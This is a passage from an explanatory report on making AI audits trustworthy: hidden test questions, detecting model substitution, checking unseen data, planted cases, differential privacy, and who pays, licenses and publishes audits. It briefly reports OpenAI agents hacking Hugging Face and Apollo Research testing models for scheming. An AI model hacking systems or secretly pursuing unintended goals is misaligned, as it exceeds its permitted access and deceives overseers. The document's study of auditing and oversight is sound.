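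Statisticians have developed ways to release less information with each score. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed one, the *Ladder*, in 2015 for machine-learning competitions. The organiser reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise the competitor sees the old score again. Suppose the step is one percentage point and the best score so far is 80%:

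| Submission | Actual score | Score the owner sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.6% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.1% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 81% |

The owner cannot tell from the table's last column that the second submission did better than the third, so it cannot use small, accidental differences to guide the next version. The Ladder also rounds the scores it releases, so the fourth appears as 81%.

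The step is hard to choose. In the example with 1,000 questions, an equally good variant scored on its own set of questions would beat the first by more than a point about 29% of the time, so a one-point step would let through many lucky results. A larger step blocks more of them but also hides real improvements. Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the displayed best score grows very slowly with the number of submissions. However, their bound on that error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of questions, so the auditor needs eight times as many questions to halve it. The method therefore suits large competitions better than a safety test with a few hundred prompts.

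Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published another method, the *reusable holdout*, in the same year. It uses two sets of questions, one the owner can see and one that stays hidden. When the owner asks for a score, the software compares the model's results on the two sets. If the results are close, the owner gets only the score on the visible set, which it could have worked out alone. If they are far apart, the owner gets the hidden score with random noise added.

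For example, if a model scored 84% on the visible questions and 83% on the hidden ones, the owner would see 84%. If it scored 90% and 82%, the owner would see roughly 82%, with some noise added, and learn that the model had fitted the practice questions too closely. Each warning uses up part of a fixed budget, and the auditor needs new hidden questions when the budget runs out. The noise follows the rules of *differential privacy*, which limit how much any single record can influence a published result. Here the records are test questions, so the owner can learn little about any one of them.

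Some benchmarks already have the two sets that this method needs. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark with separate practice and hidden prompts. AVERI later took its prompts for the Gemini pilot from this benchmark. Both methods protect the score that the owner sees during development. For a published verdict, the auditor should still run a final test on questions that have not been used earlier in the process.

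### Replacing the questions

A reserve of unused prompts, like the one MLCommons keeps, lets an auditor replace those that the owner has seen. If tests run through the owner's ordinary interface, the owner can see every prompt, so a reserve of 12,000 would supply only 12 tests of 1,000 prompts each. The reserve would last much longer if the tests ran in an enclave that hid the prompts from the owner.

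Replacing questions makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model gets 85% in spring and its successor gets 82% on new questions in autumn, the successor may be worse or the questions may be harder. The auditor can run both models on the autumn questions to find out. In case the spring model is no longer available by then, the auditor can write all the questions before the first test and divide them at random into batches of about the same difficulty, though a large reserve of questions can become outdated before the auditor uses it.

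Random batches also make leaks easier to detect. If a new model does much better on a batch the owner has seen than on one it has not, contamination is the most likely explanation. Each batch needs enough questions for this comparison, as the small FrontierMath holdout shows.

### Is the company selling the model that passed?

After the audit, the company may put a different model into service, which is called *model substitution*. Companies often do this for ordinary reasons, such as correcting faults, changing safety filters or compressing the model to save money. But the audit applies only to the version the auditor tested, and customers usually cannot tell which version they are using.

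Repeating the test and comparing scores is a poor way to find out. The auditor would need about 6,500 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in score from 80% to 78%. Sending those questions through the ordinary interface would also expose them to the company.

Comparing the answers themselves is more efficient and works with harmless prompts. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the tested model and the public service, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that typically had a 77% chance of detecting an altered model with about 10 answers per prompt. They then examined 31 commercial services offering Meta's open-weight Llama models and found that 11 gave answers measurably different from those produced by the weights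 Meta had released. The method does not show why the answers differ, which could be because a service compressed the model, changed a setting or made a mistake.

The comparison needs a trusted copy of the tested model. Anyone can download a copy of Llama, but for a proprietary model the auditor has to collect reference answers during the audit or keep access to the tested version, perhaps in an enclave.

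Statistical tests also miss subtle changes. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that methods that used only the text of the answers worked poorly when a provider had compressed the model or replaced it for only some requests. The probabilities the model assigned to each word gave stronger evidence, but many services do not reveal them. The paper suggests secure enclaves as a more reliable solution.

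Attestation lets the auditor check whether the public service runs the audited model without inferring it from the answers. The service runs in an enclave whose signed report includes a hash of the weights, and the auditor or a customer compares it with the hash from the audit. If the hardware is sound, a mismatch would reveal even a small change to the weights. The measurement must also include the software that loads the model, or the enclave could report one set of weights and use another. The report covers only requests sent to that enclave, so the customer's software should check it on every connection.

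The hardware attacks described earlier are a particular concern here because the company under suspicion may also run the machines. Anthropic's proposed proofs for individual responses would avoid this weakness, but proving every response would be too expensive, so the auditor would have to spot-check them.

Both attestation and proofs can be stricter than an auditor wants. Changing a single weight changes the hash, even if the model behaves the same, so a company that updates its model every week would fail the check every week. The audit agreement should therefore state which changes the company only has to report and which require a new test. Compression, which probably lowered the score in the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, should require a new test until the auditor has evidence that it does not affect the result.

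## How can an auditor trust data and scores it cannot inspect?

An enclave or a cryptographic proof can establish that the agreed program ran on a particular file, but the file itself may be bad. Suppose a hospital's experts have sorted 1,000 scans into "tumour" and "no tumour" and got some of them wrong. If the model is right on a fraction $a$ of the scans, the experts are wrong on a fraction $e$, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model's measured score will be about

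$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

The second term covers the scans where the model and the experts agree but are both wrong. With $a = 0.9$ and $e = 0.1$, the score is 82%. Another model might have learned the experts' habits from similar scans and make exactly the same mistakes. It would also be right on 90% of the scans but would score 100%, and attestation would confirm both scores.

An auditor who cannot look at the scans needs other evidence about them, and most of it has to come from the hospital.

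### What the auditor needs to know about the data

| What to establish | What can go wrong | A check that leaves the data in place | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The cases are copies of public scans, or invented | An inspector traces a random sample to the original records | Problems outside the sample |
| Inclusion rules | The hospital leaves out difficult patients | Counts of the patients removed at each step | Bad reasons for removing them |
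| Label quality | The experts make mistakes | A second expert labels a random sample without seeing the first labels | Mistakes that both experts make |
| Completeness | Cases or scores disappear once the results are in | A fingerprint registered before the model arrives; planted cases | Cases removed before registration |
| No overlap with training data | The model has already seen the patients | A comparison of test and training files | Altered copies |

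Inclusion rules matter as much as labels because they determine which patients the score covers. At Michigan, for example, about 30% of the sepsis cases were excluded when calculating the second Epic sepsis model's AUROC.

A hospital can tell the auditor how many patients remained after each step of selecting the test data, without naming any of them. For example, it might have treated 400 patients for brain tumours, excluded 60 who had no contrast scan and 40 who had no confirmed diagnosis, and tested the model on the other 300. The auditor can compare the 400 with the number the hospital reported to a cancer registry, and ask whether doctors will use the model on patients like the 100 it excluded.

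Overlap between the training data and the test data is hard to rule out because different people choose each. *Language model developers should report* (2024) points out that developers pick their own training data and often do not release it. Test material can end up in the training data because someone posted it online or because the test's makers built the test from public sources. Hospitals face a similar risk if they have contributed scans to public collections.

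The model owner and the hospital could compare hashes of their scans, but this finds only exact copies, so it misses a scan that someone has cropped or saved in another format. Hashes of patient numbers would still match after such changes, but they are unsafe to exchange because anyone can hash every possible number and look for matches. *Private set intersection* is a protocol that lets two parties find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. It still needs an identifier that both sides hold, and the owner may have received its training scans without patient numbers.

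### Checks that leave the data in place

The error checks and summary statistics in MedPerf's data preparation container are cheap and worth running everywhere, although neither can recognise a wrong diagnosis.

Zenk and colleagues report that the compatibility test in the FeTS challenge used a few toy cases as well as each site's own data. Strange results on the toy cases point to a software fault, while strange results on the local data alone point to a problem with the data. An auditor could also add a test model that always answers "no disease". Its score should equal the share of patients without the disease. If the hospital says that 10% of its patients have the disease and this model scores 82% instead of 90%, either the statistic or the labels must be wrong.

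Auditors can also check for changes by repeating a run. The same model should get the same score on the same files, apart from rounding, so a different score suggests that someone has altered the model or the files. A registered hash of the dataset helps the auditor tell which.

Summary statistics are weaker evidence when the audited party chooses the sample. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) found that such a sample can pass tests of representativeness and still make an unfair model look fair. They recommend large samples, several kinds of test and, where possible, access to the full dataset.

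It is safer to choose the samples for checking at random. *SIEVE* (2025) proposes this for datasets of computer code. A public record fixes the dataset and the audit rules, and public random numbers then determine which samples the checkers examine. A hospital could similarly register hashes of 2,000 cases before the auditor draws 100 of them for a second expert to label, so that it cannot swap in better cases after the draw. If the expert finds 12 wrong labels, the error rate across all the cases is about 12%, with a margin of error of 6 percentage points.

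Theorists have tried to verify data without anyone having to read samples of it. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) studies how a company could convince a customer that a dataset has some statistical property while revealing as little as possible. Earlier methods required the customer to hold a sample from the same source, with a size that grows with $\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of possible kinds of record. For a million kinds, the customer would need roughly 1,000 records. The paper describes this requirement as unrealistic in many cases, and an auditor without access to a hospital's archive would also have difficulty meeting it.

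When two experts label the same scans, the auditor has to allow for luck. If 10% of patients have a disease and each expert flags a random 10% of the scans, they will agree on about 82%. A standard measure called *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Experts who agree on 94% of these scans have a kappa of $(0.94 - 0.82)/0.18$, or about 0.67.

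A high kappa can be misleading because experts in one department may share a bad labeling habit. The auditor could expose an unusual habit without moving any private data by asking experts at every hospital to label the same 50 public scans.

Someone eventually has to visit to check where the data came from. An inspector can pick 20 case numbers at random and trace each one to the patient's record, the radiologist's report and, if there is one, the biopsy result. The FeTS organisers' experience suggests that outside inspection is worthwhile. The major errors they found in the shared cases were widespread, with a median of five bad cases per institution, and they had no access to more than half of the test cases.

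### Searching training data without reading them

An AI company's training data pose the same problem. An auditor may want to check them for dangerous material, but the company will not hand them over. *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* (Bejan and Huebner, 2024) describes a trial by OpenMined and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, in which an outside evaluator searched a language model's training data without being able to read them.

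EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a private collection with a lot of material on three biological agents. These agents, which stood in for more dangerous ones, were the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and the common respiratory virus RSV.

The example code for the trial, OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024), uses two servers. The evaluator can log in to the outer server, which holds mock data, but no outsider can reach the inner server, which holds the real data. Like Dailymotion's researchers, the evaluator used the mock data to write a search program and submitted it for review. In this arrangement, someone on the data holder's staff runs the approved code on the inner server and passes on the results.

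The program used a standard method called TF-IDF, which gives a document a high score if it often contains a word that is rare elsewhere. In a simple version, the score is

$$\text{TF-IDF} = f \times \ln\frac{N}{n},$$

where $f$ is how often the word appears in the document, $N$ is the number of documents and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 200,000 documents, three uses of a word found in only 20 of them would score about 28. Three uses of a word found in half of them would score about 2.

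| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant (precision) | Share of relevant documents that the search found (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search for "subtilis" worked best, probably because people write the name in fewer ways. The other two searches returned mostly irrelevant documents and missed about four in ten of the relevant ones. The missed documents matter more than the irrelevant results because, as EleutherAI points out, a large model can learn from a handful of documents.

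EleutherAI could calculate these figures only because it knew which documents were about the three agents. In a real audit, a search might find nothing because the data were clean or because the search was poor. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their method works before they send it. Mock data are enough to catch programming errors, but they may not contain the odd spellings and product names that cause a search to fail on real text. An auditor could also ask a third party to add known documents to the hidden collection, then check how many the search finds. The institute's documents allowed roughly the same check here.

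The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and gave the evaluator only a summary. In a real audit, that step would protect a company's secrets but also let the company remove an embarrassing match.

The trial did not resolve how an evaluator could verify that the search ran as agreed and on the promised data. An enclave could confirm that the search ran as agreed. Confirming the data is harder, because a hash can show that a collection hasn't changed but not that the company trained its model on it. A cryptographic proof of training could link the model to the collection, but the system described earlier was tested on models with only one to two billion weights.

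### When a score goes missing

A MedPerf hospital can review a score before uploading it to protect its patients' privacy, but it can also use that review to withhold a score it dislikes. A hospital that has already bought the model may not want to publish a bad result, and a low score may reflect badly on its own scanners or labels. An outside auditor cannot tell whether the hospital withheld a score for these reasons or to protect patients.

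The auditor can at least calculate how much the missing scores could change the average. Suppose 28 of 32 hospitals report scores that average 90%. The average for all 32 would be 79% if the other four scored 0% and 91% if they scored 100%. These limits are extreme, so the auditor can also try a plausible bad case, such as the four scoring 60% each, which would make the average 86%. Reporting only the 90% would hide this uncertainty.

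The MedPerf server records which datasets belong to a benchmark and which models have been run on them, which makes some omissions visible. But a hospital that can try the model before registering its dataset can choose the cases that give the score it wants. The auditor should therefore release the model only after the hospital has registered a hash of its data.

The software could publish a hash of the results file as soon as the run ends, before anyone at the hospital opens it. The hospital could still withhold the file, but it could not change a number or substitute a later run without being detected. The parties could also agree in advance on what the file will contain, so that the person who approves it can check the headings and group sizes without seeing the scores.

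### Planted cases

An auditor can test for missing cases by planting some of its own. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from a trial. The auditor adds 60 cases to the hospital's test set, and the hospital cannot tell them from the rest. Afterwards the software lists a hash of every case it scored, and the auditor looks for its 60. If the hospital drops a fraction $d$ of all cases at random, the chance that at least one of $m$ planted cases is missing follows the same formula as for randomly sampled proofs:

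$$1 - (1-d)^m.$$

With $d = 0.05$ and $m = 60$, this is about 95%. With 20 planted cases it would be 64%, and with 90 it would be 99%.

Dropping cases at random leaves the score about the same, but a dishonest hospital would drop the failures. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the hospital removes 50 of the 100 failures, the score rises from 90% to 94.7%. The auditor can still detect this with the 60 planted cases if the model fails on them as often as on the others. Each planted case then has a 10% chance of being a failure, and the hospital drops half the failures, so each has a 5% chance of being dropped, the same as if the hospital had dropped 50 cases at random.

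The best cases to plant are ones the model gets wrong, because a hospital that drops failures will never drop textbook examples that the model always gets right. The auditor can find such cases by running the model elsewhere first. If the auditor plants 20 known failures and the hospital drops half of all failures, the chance that all 20 remain is about one in a million. The auditor must then exclude the planted cases from the final score, or they will lower it.

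Planted cases are difficult to make indistinguishable from real ones, because scans carry traces of the machine that made them and staff can look up whether a patient exists. The auditor would probably need help from someone inside the hospital who does not answer to the department running the test. That person should add the cases only to the test copy, never to the records doctors use.

The same logic can work against a dishonest model owner. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which the owner must label a large set of cases without knowing which ones the auditor will use. The auditor collects the answers it wants through *private information retrieval*, a method of reading entries from a database without revealing which ones. A dishonest owner could not give special treatment only to the cases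 the auditor uses.

A hospital can also run every case and still report a false total. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests how well a fairness audit that pools results from several parties maintains its verdict as more of them cheat. The paper compares its system with medians and trimmed means, which limit the influence of extreme values.

Such methods can hide real differences between hospitals. In the earlier example of five hospitals, the average score is 84% but the median is 88%, because the median does not reflect how far the last hospital, at 63%, fell behind. If that hospital was honest, its result was the most important warning in the audit. The auditor should investigate an extreme score before discounting it.

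### What results may leave

Subtracting one published result from another can expose a small group as well as a single patient. If a hospital reports that a model was right on 170 of 200 patients, and on 168 of the 196 who were under 90, it reveals that the model was right on two of the four who were 90 or older. A local doctor might know who those four are. The hospital therefore has to check each new table against everything it has already released. If it withholds the figure for one small group, it may have to withhold a second figure so that no one can work out the first by subtraction.

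Free text is riskier because a language model that summarises clinical notes may repeat a patient's job, village or rare diagnosis, which would identify the patient even with the name removed. The hospital can grade the summaries on its own premises and release only counts, such as how many left out an allergy.

The model's code could also smuggle data out, for example by writing parts of a patient's record as ordinary-looking decimals in a column labelled "confidence". A human reviewer would be unlikely to notice. Karargyris and colleagues want MedPerf's standard terms to prohibit such abuses, but it is safer to make them difficult in the first place. Besides cutting off network access, the hospital can reject any file with an unexpected field and let only the auditor's scoring program write the results. Rounding an average score to a whole percentage also reduces the hidden information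 it can carry, from about 13 bits in the earlier example to less than 7.

These rules limit what a malicious container can send, but they also remove details that an honest auditor could use. With scores rounded to whole percentages, the auditor could not tell 89.6% from 90.4%.

### Adding noise to a score

Minimum group sizes and rounding are rules of thumb. Differential privacy, which the reusable holdout applied to test questions, offers a measurable guarantee for patients. A procedure $M$ for releasing a noisy result is differentially private, with privacy parameter $\varepsilon$, if

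$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S]$$

for any set of possible results $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one patient. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

For a count, such as the number of patients on whom the model was right, one patient can change the true value by at most 1. The hospital can meet the definition by adding noise from a *Laplace distribution*, in which values near zero are most likely and larger ones are exponentially less likely. The distribution's scale, which is also the average size of the noise, has to be $1/\varepsilon$, or 2 when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. With that much noise, someone who thought the model equally likely to have been right or wrong about a particular patient could become at most 62% sure from the published count, even if they knew the result for everyone else.

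The cost depends on the size of the group:

| Patients in the group | Average change in the score | Range that covers 95% of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 points | ±0.6 points |
| 200 | 1 point | ±3 points |
| 20 | 10 points | ±30 points |

The noise is much smaller than the ordinary sampling error for 1,000 patients, but it makes the score almost useless for 20. An auditor testing a model on a rare disease will often have a group that small. Pooling scores from different hospitals helps because the noise partly cancels out. If 30 hospitals each test 100 patients, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points at each hospital but only about 0.5 in the pooled score.

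Each additional result weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten counts that all include the same patient, each with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 5. To keep the total at 0.5, the hospital would have to use a noise scale of 20 for each count, which shifts a score from 1,000 patients by 2 points on average. The $\varepsilon$ values for separate counts of small and large tumours do not add up if each patient is in only one group. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which breakdowns it needs most.

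Noise also complicates some of the other checks. If the hospital adds fresh noise every time the auditor repeats a test, the average of 100 runs will have only about a tenth as much noise, and most of the protection will be gone. The hospital should store the first published result and return it each time. The hospital's staff also should not be able to redraw the noise until they get a score they like. To prevent this, the software can draw the noise once inside an enclave, where neither the hospital nor the auditor can see or choose it.

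### Reading the failures

Even an accurate score does not show which kinds of cases a model gets wrong. Suppose two models each miss 100 tumours out of 1,000. One fails on blurred scans, which a technician would notice and repeat, while the other fails on small tumours in scans that look normal. The second model is much more dangerous, but the scores are identical. An auditor could ask for separate results on small tumours, but only after suspecting that size was the problem.

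The FeTS organisers faced this limit at the hospitals whose scans they could not see. In the EleutherAI trial, examining the missed documents showed that many were about commercial products and laboratory supplies. An evaluator who received only the recall figure would not have known how to improve the search. EleutherAI suggests that a data holder could release a small sample of missed documents, which may be possible for web text but is harder for medical records.

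A common compromise is to let vetted reviewers read the failures inside the data holder's environment. A radiologist working for the auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement, study the worst cases on a hospital computer, and leave with counts and a short description that the hospital has checked. The radiologist would not have to read every failure, because if one kind of mistake accounts for at least 5% of them, a random sample of 60 will include an example about 95% of the time, by the same formula as for planted cases.

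Inside access takes time and money, and the data holder still controls what the auditor sees. The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach shows the value and limits of such access. The three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their analysis ran to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and gave far more detail than a score could. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although their report says the period it covers starts on 26 June.

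OpenAI could redact the report, so the investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Similarly, if a hospital removed a patient's case from reviewers' notes, the reviewers could not describe the patient but could say whether the removal affected their findings.

Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. An auditor can combine the two by having outsiders design the test and calculate the scores, while a few reviewers inside read a random sample of failures. The auditor should draw the sample, because a hospital that chose the cases could show the reviewers only the excusable mistakes.

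AI models may eventually do some of this reading. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verifying claims about AI, lists as an open question how to use AI models to analyse confidential data and share only combined results. A model running inside the hospital could sort 1,000 failures into agreed categories and release the counts. It would make mistakes, so a human reviewer would still need to read some of the cases, including a few the model had put under "other".

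## Who sets the rules, pays for the audit and publishes the result?

Reviewers need a data holder's permission to read its failures, and the public learns what they found only if someone has agreed to publish it. The parties should settle such questions before the test runs, because once a score exists, everyone knows which rules would help them.

### Eight decisions

The table lists the main decisions and who made each one in AVERI's test of Gemini. In MedPerf, the benchmark committee makes the first and fourth decisions.

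| Decision | Who could hold it | What can go wrong | AVERI's Gemini test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of test | Auditor, regulator or committee | The owner picks a test it will pass | AVERI, using MLCommons' unused prompts |
| Approval of code | Each party whose secrets the code could expose | One party blocks the audit by never approving | Google and AVERI |
| Hosting and the power to switch off | Model owner, data holder or an outside cloud company | The host stops a run for its own reasons | Google |
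| Grading | Auditor, panel or agreed program | The grader favours one side in close cases | AVERI |
| Payment | Owner, buyers, insurers, government or donors | The auditor goes easy on whoever pays | AVERI took no payment for the work |
| Publication | Auditor, owner or regulator | Bad results stay private | Google received a confidential report; no score came out |
| Appeal | Independent panel | The owner uses appeals to cause delay | No published procedure |
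| Retesting | Auditor or regulator | The result outlives the model it describes | No published schedule |

AVERI and Google could leave the last two open because no decision depended on the result. Suppose instead that a regulator will block a new chatbot if more than 3% of its answers to an auditor's 1,000 hidden prompts are unsafe. The auditor chooses the prompts, and the company names the exact model and settings it intends to sell. The company pays the whole fee in advance, so it can't withhold money after a bad result.

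Each side then has, say, ten working days to approve the other's code. A refusal just ends a voluntary pilot, but it would let a company escape a compulsory audit. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation to settle disputes over access quickly. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

The enclave runs in the company's own cloud, so the company can switch it off. The company can't see the answers, but it could switch off the enclave, blame a technical fault and come back with a different version of the model. The report should therefore list every start and stop, and any repeat run should use the same files.

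The auditor marks 40 answers (4%) as unsafe, and the company appeals. The company has not seen the questions, so it cannot easily dispute the grades, and showing it the 40 prompts would spoil them for later tests. An independent panel therefore regrades those answers in confidence. If the panel clears 12 of them, the rate falls to 2.8% and the company passes.

But the panel should also look for mistakes in the company's favour. Suppose it checks 240 of the 960 answers the auditor marked as safe and finds three unsafe ones. The best estimate for all 960 is 12 unsafe answers, which brings the total back to 40. With a result this close to the limit, the panel should probably check all 960.

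The auditor publishes the final score, the number of prompts and the outcome of the appeal. Before publication, the company can correct factual errors in the report, but it can't veto the conclusions. The report also states when the result expires. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should lapse automatically after a material change to the model, its safety settings or the way the company offers it. They admit that nobody has agreed on what counts as material, so the contract has to define it.

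### What the law requires

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California and New York already had laws on large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The magazine Governing reported that the bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, with the backing of AI companies.

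The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. It covers developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over $10^{26}$ calculations. Each developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the act's main requirements, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, though the developer's plan must explain how it uses third parties to assess those risks.

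The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to work on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit provisions do not protect the auditor's secrets from the company, so Illinois permits audits with hidden questions but does not require them.

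The company makes most of the eight decisions. It chooses and pays the auditor. It must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions where possible. The state can request the report, subject to the same redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the maximum fine as \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, \$3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue.

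The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a guide that companies can sign to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The access must also be free for models that could pose "systemic risks", according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*.

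The code does not spell out what "appropriate" means in practice, but it can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. A double-blind test could plausibly count as innovative, but under these terms a company could also offer an ordinary interface that lets it read every question. The code therefore requires outside access, and it allows but does not require the questions to be hidden from the company.

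Under the EU's European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025, an applicant can get a permit to use health data, such as hospital records, to test and evaluate algorithms, including AI systems. Permit holders must work inside a *secure processing environment*, a controlled computer system from which they can take only non-personal results, such as overall scores. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

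An auditor could test the tumour model in such an environment. The regulation would keep the scans there but would not necessarily hide them from the auditor, who could work with records stripped of direct identifiers. The regulation comes closer than the other two to requiring audits on protected data. But a company with secret weights would have to bring them into a system someone else runs, and might reasonably ask for an enclave as well.

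Carly Tryens of AVERI complains that current rules require audits to be secure and private but give little guidance on how to achieve this, according to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*. Her criticism fits Illinois, where a company could comply with the law by having the auditor read documents in a locked room.

### Who should pay the auditor?

Illinois bans a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, as well as fees that depend on the result. But an auditor still knows that it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. If a company pays \$1 million a year and usually keeps an auditor for five years, a harsh report in the first year puts \$4 million in future fees at risk.

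AVERI avoids this by refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Its donors include foundations, individuals and some non-executive employees of those companies, and no donor provides most of the money, according to Brundage in *The Launch of AVERI*. But one donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes AI standards and could benefit if audits became common.

It would also be hard to fund audits across the industry with donations. Kahn reports that AVERI wanted \$13 million to support 14 staff for two years, or about \$460,000 per person per year. It had raised \$7.5 million by January. AVERI describes itself as a think tank and does only pilot audits.

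It does accept API credits, which let it query commercial models without paying. MINT Research lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab as donors. Credits can't pay salaries, so they probably give a company less influence than cash would. But if a company stopped providing them, an auditor that relied on them would have to pay for access or test less. A legal right to free access, like the one the EU code aims to provide, would remove that risk.

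FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, takes the opposite approach. In *We are committed to transparency*, it says that it charges companies for its services "to avoid subsidizing private actors" and has strict safeguards for its independence. The concern about subsidies is a reasonable objection to AVERI's model, since donors would be paying for a service to some of the world's richest companies. According to *Our funding*, Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations and some from AI companies such as Google. The FrontierMath dispute shows why a tester with such contracts should disclose them before it publishes a score.

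Brundage has suggested two ways to pay for audits on a large scale. AI companies could contribute to a common fund, or each could pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor. For example, a company could pay a fixed fee to an independent body, which would assign an auditor from a list. The auditor would then not lose its next job for writing a harsh report. But companies would have a reason to influence the independent body, so it would need its own rules on funding and conflicts of interest.

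This seems better than the Illinois arrangement, but it needs a law or an agreement among companies, because a company that can choose its auditor has little reason to give up that choice. Brundage and colleagues require payment from someone other than the audited company only at the third of their four levels of assurance.

Customers, insurers and investors could also demand audits, as Brundage told Kahn. An insurer that covers losses from a model's mistakes has good reason to want an accurate score but less reason to publish it, since rival insurers could use it to set their own prices.

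Money can also reach an audit through its suppliers. OpenMined, whose software ran the Gemini test, acknowledges early funding from Google, and Coefficient Giving supports both OpenMined and AVERI. Neither fact is evidence that anyone distorted the test. But the auditor relies on the software to keep its questions secret, so an audit report should disclose who funded the software's makers as well as who paid the auditor.

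### Should auditors need a licence?

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities certify or accredit outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme with several tiers, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to inspect financial auditors. An equivalent for AI could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and Brundage and colleagues would also let it impose fines.

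Hidden tests strengthen the case for a licence, because an accrediting body could inspect questions that other experts never get to see.

Illinois chose to require "demonstrated competence" from auditors rather than a licence, including experience of working with technical experts in frontier-model safety. This lets more organisations enter the market, which matters because few people have the necessary mix of skills and AI companies often hire them away. Brundage proposes addressing the shortage by building teams from accounting firms, security testers, nonprofits and universities. A licence that required every skill from one organisation could exclude such teams.

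Licensing auditors also requires a standard to enforce. AVERI staff helped to write one of the first, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed one. A strict licence based on today's standards could reward auditors for following procedures that soon become outdated.

But without oversight, a company can hire the most lenient auditor that meets the minimum. A possible compromise is to let any competent organisation start work, then have a public body re-examine a random sample of audits and ban auditors that did them badly. Illinois already requires companies to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but the legislature would still have to give the public body a right to see it.

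### How much should the auditor see?

A double-blind test can hide the questions perfectly and still tell the auditor very little about the company. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI saw the model's answers but not its training data or the decisions behind its release. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that give auditors progressively more access:

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
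|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | \$300,000–\$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals, part of the training data, safety records and staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | \$1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
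| 4. Very high | Continuous | The above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As of January 2026, they considered the third very difficult and the fourth infeasible. The Gemini pilot used hardware attestation, a tool from the fourth level, but did not give AVERI a deeper view of the model than the first level would.

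Apollo Research tests models for *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend). In July 2026 it called for *training-run assessments*, so that auditors would examine the training process as well as the finished model. MINT Research describes these assessments in three tiers. Auditors would first test versions of the model saved during training. They would then examine the training data, the tasks and rewards, and the model's attempts at those tasks. Finally, they would review how the developer responded to warning signs.

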